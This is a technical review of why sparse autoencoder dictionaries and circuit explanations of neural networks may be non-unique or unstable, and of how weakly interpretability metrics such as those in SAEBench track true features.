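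Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in language models, because anyone can check which words start with S. In one of the dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seems to detect these words, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

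They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and varying the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve it. Feature splitting is less troublesome because a researcher who finds the separate latents can combine them. One dictionary, for example, had one latent for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l". With absorption, the texts on which a latent fires all fit its label, so reading them doesn't reveal the cases it misses. A latent that seems to track deception could have similar gaps.

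### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse dictionaries can be unique under the right conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data of the form

$$y = A a$$

where the *m* columns of *A* are fixed directions and *a* is a list of *m* strengths, at most *k* of which are not zero. They proved that, under two conditions, any other dictionary of *m* directions that rebuilds the data exactly with at most *k* active at a time must be the original, apart from the order of the directions and the scale of each.

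One condition on the directions, the *spark condition*, is that two different lists of at most *k* nonzero strengths never produce the same activation. Equivalently, no direction in any group of 2*k* is a weighted sum of the others. Dictionary B violates this for *k* = 2, because the activation (2, 1) equals both 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) and (1, 0) + (1, 1). Two researchers could therefore agree on every direction in B and still disagree about which latents are active.

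The other condition is that the data must include enough examples of every combination of *k* directions. If the strengths are random, *k* + 1 examples of each combination are enough. The small test by Song and colleagues had 16 features with 3 active at a time, which gives 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples would be enough, and they used 50,000. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active, the same formula gives about 10<sup>182</sup> examples. Fewer may be enough, and Hillar and Sommer think these numbers could be lowered, but no language model will ever process 10<sup>182</sup> examples.

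Uniqueness also holds only among dictionaries of the same size and with the same limit on active latents. If an experimenter assumes three directions and one active latent, B is the only dictionary that rebuilds the three activations, even if the data came from A. If the assumed size or limit is wrong, a dictionary can therefore be wrong even when a theorem proves it unique.

Song and colleagues argue that training pushes TopK autoencoders toward these conditions, since the design fixes *k* and training lowers the reconstruction error. They prove that the learned dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the error is exactly zero and every possible list of *k* strengths occurs as the code of some training example. Neither requirement is realistic, because autoencoders for language models always leave some error and there are infinitely many possible lists. Song and colleagues suggest approximating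 the second requirement with diverse training data.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the exact conditions with approximate ones. The reconstruction error must be low, the data must be dense enough, directions that occur together must be distinct enough, and latents must occur in varied enough combinations. They report that their modified autoencoders learn dictionaries that approximately satisfy the requirement about distinct directions, which they checked only on combinations that actually occur. They also say it is poorly understood whether ordinary sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries for which the active latents are identifiable.

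When features form a hierarchy, the theory's requirement of varied combinations can rule out a dictionary whose latents fire correctly and allow one with a hidden gap. The requirement implies that any latent can be the only one that two examples have in common. Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S", and both fire whenever they should. Any two examples that share "short" then also share "starts with S", so this dictionary fails the requirement. A dictionary with absorption can meet it, because its latent for "starts with S" stays off on "short".

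Other results depend on different assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best possible autoencoder recovers every feature in the limit where features are almost never active together, provided it has enough latents and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The three arrows at 120 degrees meet the last condition, but at most 2*m* directions can meet it in *m* dimensions, so it rules out heavy superposition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows for an unknown number of features and identifies the smallest set that fits, given a limit on how many can occur in one example and some further conditions. For the three activations above, choosing the smallest dictionary gives A, while choosing the fewest active latents gives B.

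| Condition for a unique dictionary | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | In dispute |
| The dictionary size and the limit on active latents are correct | Unknown |
| Different sparse combinations give clearly different activations | Researchers can check a learned dictionary on observed data, but not the model's unknown features |
| The data contains enough different combinations | Out of reach for the exact theorem, unverified for weaker versions |
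| Reconstruction is exact or nearly exact | Never exact, and sometimes not close |

### One small network, 45,702 explanations

Circuits have the same problem as dictionaries. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and used the network to test two common ways of finding an explanation. The network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for an exhaustive search.

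Many researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in a network that computes XOR by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, with separate ranges of activation for "true" and "false". Several gates can fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if values above 0.5 count as true, and AND if only values above 1.5 do. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

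Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be written as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", and Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas of limited depth. They tested two of them on this network, using interchange interventions to check whether groups of neurons behaved like the variables in the formula. They found 159 mappings between variables and neurons with a perfect score, including some for each of the two formulas.

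Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with one another, but many differ only in the gate they assign to one neuron, so they are not all independent theories of the network. The search also missed many candidates because it assigned each gate to a single neuron and covered only two of the 56 formulas. Allowing arbitrarily complicated mappings would add still more.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because there were too many large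 circuits to check. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Extrapolating from these networks to language models is hard. When a network learned several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates. A language model is vastly larger, which suggests more explanations, but it also has vastly more to do, which suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues also examined a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the full network has at least that many if it has any. They accept that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but argue that someone would then have to show why it disappears.

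Stricter standards would eliminate some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and that researchers should combine several kinds of test. Another response is to accept any explanation that is useful enough for its purpose.

### Another seed, another dictionary

Researchers can train several dictionaries for a language model and compare them, though they can't list every possible one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched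 those of the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were harder to interpret than shared latents, but some had clear and accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in a dictionary trained with a second seed was unrelated. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary would probably not have known that this latent could be found. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

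Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Training stops at different optima depending on where it started. This is a separate problem from the one in the example with A and B, where the loss is clearly lower for one of the two, possibly the wrong one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each latent's nearest neighbor in every other dictionary, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The average hides a split, because many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. They also compared designs:

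| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training did not remove the unstable latents, whose share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But they mattered less than the stable ones. Unstable latents fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. The unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

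Different runs placed the unstable latents in much the same region of activation space but divided that region differently. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found roughly the right region for the other 20, but a latent there reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Two researchers could therefore agree that a model uses a certain plane but disagree about every feature in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

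### Another size, another dictionary

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its contents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size yields a *canonical* set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and used two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

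An experiment tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger one. If a latent had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so it carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. If a latent did have a close counterpart, adding it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Replacing the smaller dictionary's latents with their counterparts from the larger one fixed this.

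Larger dictionaries are therefore more complete, but Leask and colleagues found that the latents in them are often not atomic. They trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary to reconstruct each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The components of a latent for Albert Einstein included directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's components picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

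Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. The breakdown of "Einstein" does not show that GPT-2 computes with "scientist" and "Germany". The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it is also a sparse autoencoder, so its components could be artifacts of its size and sparsity. The study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

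### Better training and higher consistency

Song and colleagues reject the conclusion that inconsistency is unavoidable. They want researchers to treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement and report it routinely, because without it every new dictionary needs new labels and nobody can replicate a circuit built from an old one. They propose measuring consistency with the mean correlation coefficient, computed between two learned dictionaries instead of between a learned dictionary and the true one.

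On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached a consistency of about 0.80 with the training settings that maximized it. Common latents were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.964 for the most frequent group and 0.514 for the rarest. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how well the descriptions of two matched latents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs averaged 8.28 and the least similar 1.71.

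The 0.80 consistency and the 42% of shared latents measure different things. Song and colleagues averaged the similarity of all matched decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted the latents that passed a threshold for both encoder and decoder. The dictionaries also differed in size and came from different parts of the model. Findings also differ on whether TopK is more consistent than the standard design. Song and colleagues found that it is, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. These results show that training choices greatly affect consistency, and that rare latents remain unreliable even when those choices are good.

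### Why agreement is not proof

If two dictionaries disagree and there is a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two matched latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same true direction, which puts them about 18 degrees away from it. They can then be at most about 36 degrees apart, with a cosine of at least 0.80. If their cosine is below 0.80, at least one of them is more than 18 degrees from the true direction. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, because two latents can be identical and both be far from the true direction.

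Different runs can easily agree on features that aren't the true concepts, because every run uses the same loss and therefore has the same bias. All runs that rebuild the three activations with one active latent out of three will find dictionary B. On a feature hierarchy, the loss favors absorbing the more general feature in every run. The standard design was by far the most stable in the GPT-2 comparison, but it was also the one that produced absorption in the test with four planted features. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs only as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts. Nobody can check whether a run has found those concepts without access to them.

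Song and colleagues tested their measure on planted features, where they could compare consistency with the truth. The two rose together when the autoencoder had exactly as many latents as there were features. In other settings they came apart:

| Setting | Match with the planted features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 features, 160 latents | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 features, 80 latents | 0.75 | 0.60 |
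| 800 features in 1 group, 80 latents | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 800 features in 100 groups, 80 latents | 0.746 | 0.665 |

In the top row, the autoencoders had found the features, but they had twice as many latents as they needed, so they represented some features more than once, and differently each time. Low consistency can therefore come from surplus latents rather than missed features. The last two rows come from a separate experiment, in which only features from the same group could occur together. Dividing the features into more groups made the runs agree more with each other but did not improve their match with the true features, which was weak in both cases. These activations had 20 dimensions, where even a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 others.

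Researchers can also raise consistency by selecting which latents to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It should be easier to replicate, but if the recurring latents share an error, selecting them preserves it.

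Consistency across seeds is more useful as evidence that a latent is not an accident of the starting weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds along with reconstruction quality, and presenting the latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features.

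## What the substitute scores measure

Researchers have no list of true features to grade a dictionary against, so they rely on substitute scores, mostly of four kinds. *Explained variance* measures how closely the dictionary rebuilds activations. *Automated interpretation* measures how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. *Sparse probing* measures how well a few latents predict whether a concept is present. *Attribute editing* measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes a version of each.

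### Explained variance

This score needs only a sample of activations and the autoencoder's reconstructions of them:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always returns the mean scores 0.

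A high value shows that the directions and strengths together come close to the activations on average. The experiments with planted features showed that this can happen even when nearly all the directions are wrong. The average also gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose activations vary along one direction with variance 90 and along ten others with variance 1 each. An autoencoder that rebuilds only the first direction scores 0.90, even if the model's predictions depend mainly on the other ten.

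A related test replaces the activation with its reconstruction inside the running model and compares the resulting rise in the model's loss with the rise from setting the activation to zero. This can reveal when the reconstruction omits small but important components. But neither measure can distinguish between two dictionaries that both reconstruct the activations perfectly, like A and B in the example with French and legal text.

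### From top examples to a score

Nobody can read through tens of thousands of latents by hand, so language models write the descriptions and also grade them. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure:

1. Choose 200 latents at random, leaving out those that almost never fire.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 passages on which it fires most strongly.
3. Give these passages to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and ask for a short description, such as "math expressions".
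4. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it doesn't.
5. Give a separate copy of GPT-4o mini the description and ask it to predict, for each passage, whether the latent fires.
6. Count the share of correct predictions. Guessing gives 0.5.

Other versions change the prediction task. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. In *simulation*, an older method that takes more compute, a model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

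A high score shows that the description helps the judge tell passages that activate the latent from random text. But the score can be high even if the description is far too broad, because half the test passages activate the latent, while almost no ordinary text does. Suppose the judge classifies 90% of each kind of passage correctly, for a score of 0.90, and the latent fires on one ordinary passage in 1,000. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the latent, along with 9,990 of the 99,900 that don't. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the passages it picked out would activate the latent.

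The score is also a poor test for gaps. The latent for words that start with S did not fire on "short", but the 50 random passages would rarely include such an exception. Like any evidence about firing, the score also doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction.

### One direction, several meanings

The passages in step 2 come from one collection of text, and another collection might suggest a different description. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and others, found this problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's final layer, or a direction combining several neurons, could share a clear pattern in one dataset that did not hold in another. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have concluded that the neuron or direction stood for a single, simple concept.

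Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences. Suppose, for example, that the reading along a direction is *p* + *q*, where *p* measures how much a text is about sports and *q* how much it resembles spoken dialogue. In an encyclopedia, *p* ranges from 0 to 3 and *q* is always close to 0, so the passages with the highest readings are all about sports. In a collection of plays, *q* varies and *p* is close to 0, so the top passages are all lively conversation. Each label predicts readings well on new passages from the collection it came from, but describes only part of what the direction measures.

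Automated interpretation has the same weakness if the test passages come from the same source as the examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished directions that track a concept within one dataset from those that track it across datasets.

### Sparse probing and attribute editing

Sparse probing starts from a concept rather than a latent. The researcher takes labeled texts, such as positive and negative product reviews, and computes every latent's value on them. The researcher then picks the *k* latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. The concepts in SAEBench include professions, sentiment, natural languages, programming languages and news topics.

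High accuracy with *k* = 1 shows that a single latent carries much of the information about a concept. But the procedure selects that latent from the whole dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The researcher also chooses the concepts, so the score covers only the few latents that match them.

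Because no ground truth exists for a model's concepts, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* instead tests whether the latents improve on simpler methods. It compared probes built on latents with ordinary probes under difficult conditions. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that, in this comparison, plain logistic regression did better when data was scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test texts differed from the training texts. This counts against the latents as a practical tool, but a dictionary of true features could also do worse than an ordinary probe, since the ordinary probe can use every part of the activation.

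Attribute editing tests cause and effect. SAEBench uses the RAVEL method, which works with facts about things such as cities. The autoencoder encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained *mask* selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the altered latents back into an activation, and the model continues the text. If the mask is meant to change the country, the continuation should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The score averages two parts, *cause* (whether the intended attribute changed) and *isolation* (whether the others stayed the same).

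A high score shows that some set of latents can carry a city's country separately from its language, but not that any single latent stands for the country, because the mask can combine many latents. Middling scores also look better than they are, because the score averages cause and isolation. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation.

### Which scores depend on the directions

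Chanin shuffled the latents' directions in a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B to test which scores depend on those directions. Every latent then fired exactly as before but had another latent's direction. Chanin also built an autoencoder with random weights, adjusted so that about as many latents were active at once as in the public dictionary.

| Score | Trained | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
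|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Attribute editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The automated interpretation and sparse probing scores did not change, because neither method uses the directions. These scores can support the claim that a latent fires on code errors, but not that its direction is a unit of the model's computation. The attribute editing score fell sharply, so it depends on the directions.

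Training matters too, since random weights lowered all three scores. But the random autoencoder reached 0.744 on probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, and an arbitrary projection preserves some of it. A reader who saw only the 0.744 could mistake the random autoencoder for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

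A dictionary can also score well on an untrained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several other versions of it. One had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained embeddings and had everything else randomized. A third was the model before training. The control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

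They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored their descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomized versions were also closer to each other than to the control on several measures of reconstruction quality. The two versions differed more in smaller models, and the randomized versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low.

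This is probably because a randomized transformer still receives the same input for the same word. In a model with entirely random weights, one latent fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In another randomized model, the language model described a latent that fired on "small" as responding to adjectives of size. That label suggests a concept and would score well against random passages, but the latent could be detecting only one word.

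Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. The average score obscured this difference because recognizing a single word counted as much as recognizing an abstract idea.

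Random weights can also preserve patterns that were already in the text. If an input is the sum $a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2$, multiplying it by a matrix *W* gives

$$W(a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2) = a_1 (W f_1) + a_2 (W f_2)$$

The strengths are the same and only the directions have changed, so if the input was a sparse sum, the output is too. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with ReLU seemed to preserve this kind of structure or even add to it. An autoencoder can therefore find regularities that come from language and the architecture rather than from anything the model learned.

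Some researchers found the result less damaging than the title suggests. One reply in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe automatically. It also noted that Anthropic had run a random-weights control on a one-layer model in 2023. That control also produced many single-token latents, but Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of the others. Karvonen and colleagues scored dictionaries for chess and Othello models against the real board, and these also did far worse when the models had random weights.

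A dictionary can get a high average score for automated interpretation even when the model has learned nothing, so a high average can't show by itself that a dictionary has captured what a model learned. Heap and colleagues' result concerns these averages, and they don't claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than dictionaries for random ones.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

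Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents, and compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and never change. Only the thresholds for firing and the decoder learn.
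- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

In the paper's headline comparison, the handicapped versions came close to fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for attribute editing. The detailed results for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

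| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single version comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every score. The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen one. Across all models and layers, with three training runs of each version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

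Some of the close results are also weak evidence about the dictionaries. On the later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 for editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about the same.

A partly frozen autoencoder can still learn, and how much this matters depends on the version and the score. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is all that automated interpretation and probing measure. Good scores for this version therefore show that useful firing patterns can accompany arbitrary directions, as Chanin's shuffling also showed, not that a random dictionary passes the test. The directions in the best frozen decoders weren't entirely arbitrary, because they were drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations.

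The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison for scores that depend on firing. Its single-latent probing score was 0.638, which is 0.138 above guessing, compared with 0.221 above guessing for the trained version. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Learning when to fire therefore raises both scores, although the frozen encoder achieved more than half of the trained version's probing gain over guessing.

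The objection is strongest against the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that if a true feature has an arbitrary direction, the chance that any latent is allowed to match it exactly is less than 1 in 10<sup>315</sup>. They conclude that this version succeeds through tiny adjustments to random directions. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If *r* is the starting direction, a latent can move to

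$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. Training can choose *u* freely, so the latent can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The activations here have 2,304 dimensions, where even the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 has learned a great deal.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, single-latent probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. Even this limit allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a chosen feature, so it doesn't rule out learning.

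The objection defeats the idea that random directions do as well as learned ones, but it doesn't make the scores evidence that the learned directions are correct. If the model's features are unrelated to the random starting directions, no soft-frozen latent can get within about 47 degrees of a typical feature. The soft-frozen version still matched the fully trained one on editing, the only one of the three downstream scores that depends on directions. A score that misses errors this large can't show that a direction is right. Korznikov and colleagues similarly present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

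### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers also use the scores to choose between dictionary designs. This requires less than certifying a feature, because a score only has to be higher for the better dictionary. Chanin tested whether the SAEBench scores meet this requirement, using repeated runs, dictionaries saved at different points in training, and planted features.

The audit covered two more scores. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. If all the doctors in its training data are men and everyone in the other profession is a woman, it can identify doctors by their gender. The test zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one of them, and checks whether that classifier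 loses more accuracy than the others. The number of latents removed can be varied in both tests.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Change during training | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | Improves | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | Improves | Impossible to test |
| Attribute editing | 0.004 | Improves | Impossible to test |
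| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | Worsens for 2 of 4 autoencoders | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | Worsens for 4 of 4 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | Worsens for 4 of 4 | 0.60 |

The smallest reliable difference is estimated by scoring one dictionary five times with different random seeds. It applies when a researcher runs the test once on each of two dictionaries. For single-latent probing, it is larger than the 0.03 gap between the scores of 0.69 and 0.72 in the headline result of Korznikov and colleagues. They averaged three runs, so it does not apply directly to their result, but the test's imprecision may still explain part of the near tie.

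Chanin treats the decline of SCR and TPP during training as a clear failure of both metrics, since it implies that a barely trained dictionary is better than a finished one. That follows only if training improves a dictionary in every respect. Feature absorption lowers the training loss, so some dictionaries could get worse at isolating concepts as training continues. But tests with planted features provide separate evidence against SCR. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and compared their SCR scores with how well they matched the true directions. When the test removed 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even when it removed the standard 10, an artificial dictionary made of the correct features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

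TPP did no better at its standard setting of 10 latents, where its scores had almost no correlation with the true match. With 500 latents the correlation was 0.60, but it was 0.71 when Chanin tested features that the dictionaries were too small to have latents for. So the score seems to measure something other than how well a dictionary represents the tested features.

Of the substitute scores, sparse probing agreed best with the ground truth, but it stopped distinguishing between dictionaries long before they were correct. Probes using 16 latents detected individual planted features with more than 99% accuracy on nearly every autoencoder, though the autoencoders' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

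This check doesn't work for automated interpretation or attribute editing. Synthetic features are only numbers, so there is no text for a language model to describe and no model whose answers an edit could change. As a result, nobody has used planted features to calibrate the two scores that come closest to measuring what a latent means and what it does.

Researchers usually compare designs that differ only slightly, so Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores, counting different settings of the same test separately, differed between the variants by clearly more than chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, two came from a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, and one was the attribute-editing score. On several of the others, a different variant came out best with each of the three seeds. The scores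 also mostly ranked the variants differently from one another, although their rankings agreed moderately well for autoencoders with very different designs.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and building better tests, modeled on the larger version of sparse probing. The evidence comes mainly from one language model and one family of synthetic data, so the exact figures may not hold for others. But the audit gives good reason to distrust claims that a new design is better when they rest on a small improvement in a single run.

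### Agreement among explainers

If no single description is trustworthy, one might ask several language models for descriptions and check whether they agree. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach from social research, where several people independently code the same interview and compare their results. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described all 16,384 latents in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, and three automatic tests scored each description.

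The system splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If a model's description has *p* phrases, each has a weight of 1/*p*, so that long descriptions don't count for more. With three models, the agreement score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3} \sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, w_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of models with a phrase in group *k* and $w_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in it. Suppose that one model writes "missing items" and "legal citations", another writes only "things that are absent", and the third writes "missing information" and "formal tone". The three phrases about absence form a group with a weight of 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2. All three models contributed, so the group counts in full. The other two phrases have no partners and count for nothing, which makes the score 2/3.

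People then judge some of the latents, viewing the groups and test scores beside the texts. A simple classifier uses their judgments to label the rest. Three experts tried the system. They and the classifier labeled 45–51% of the latents "well explained" and 43–46% "noisy activation", which means the texts had no coherent pattern.

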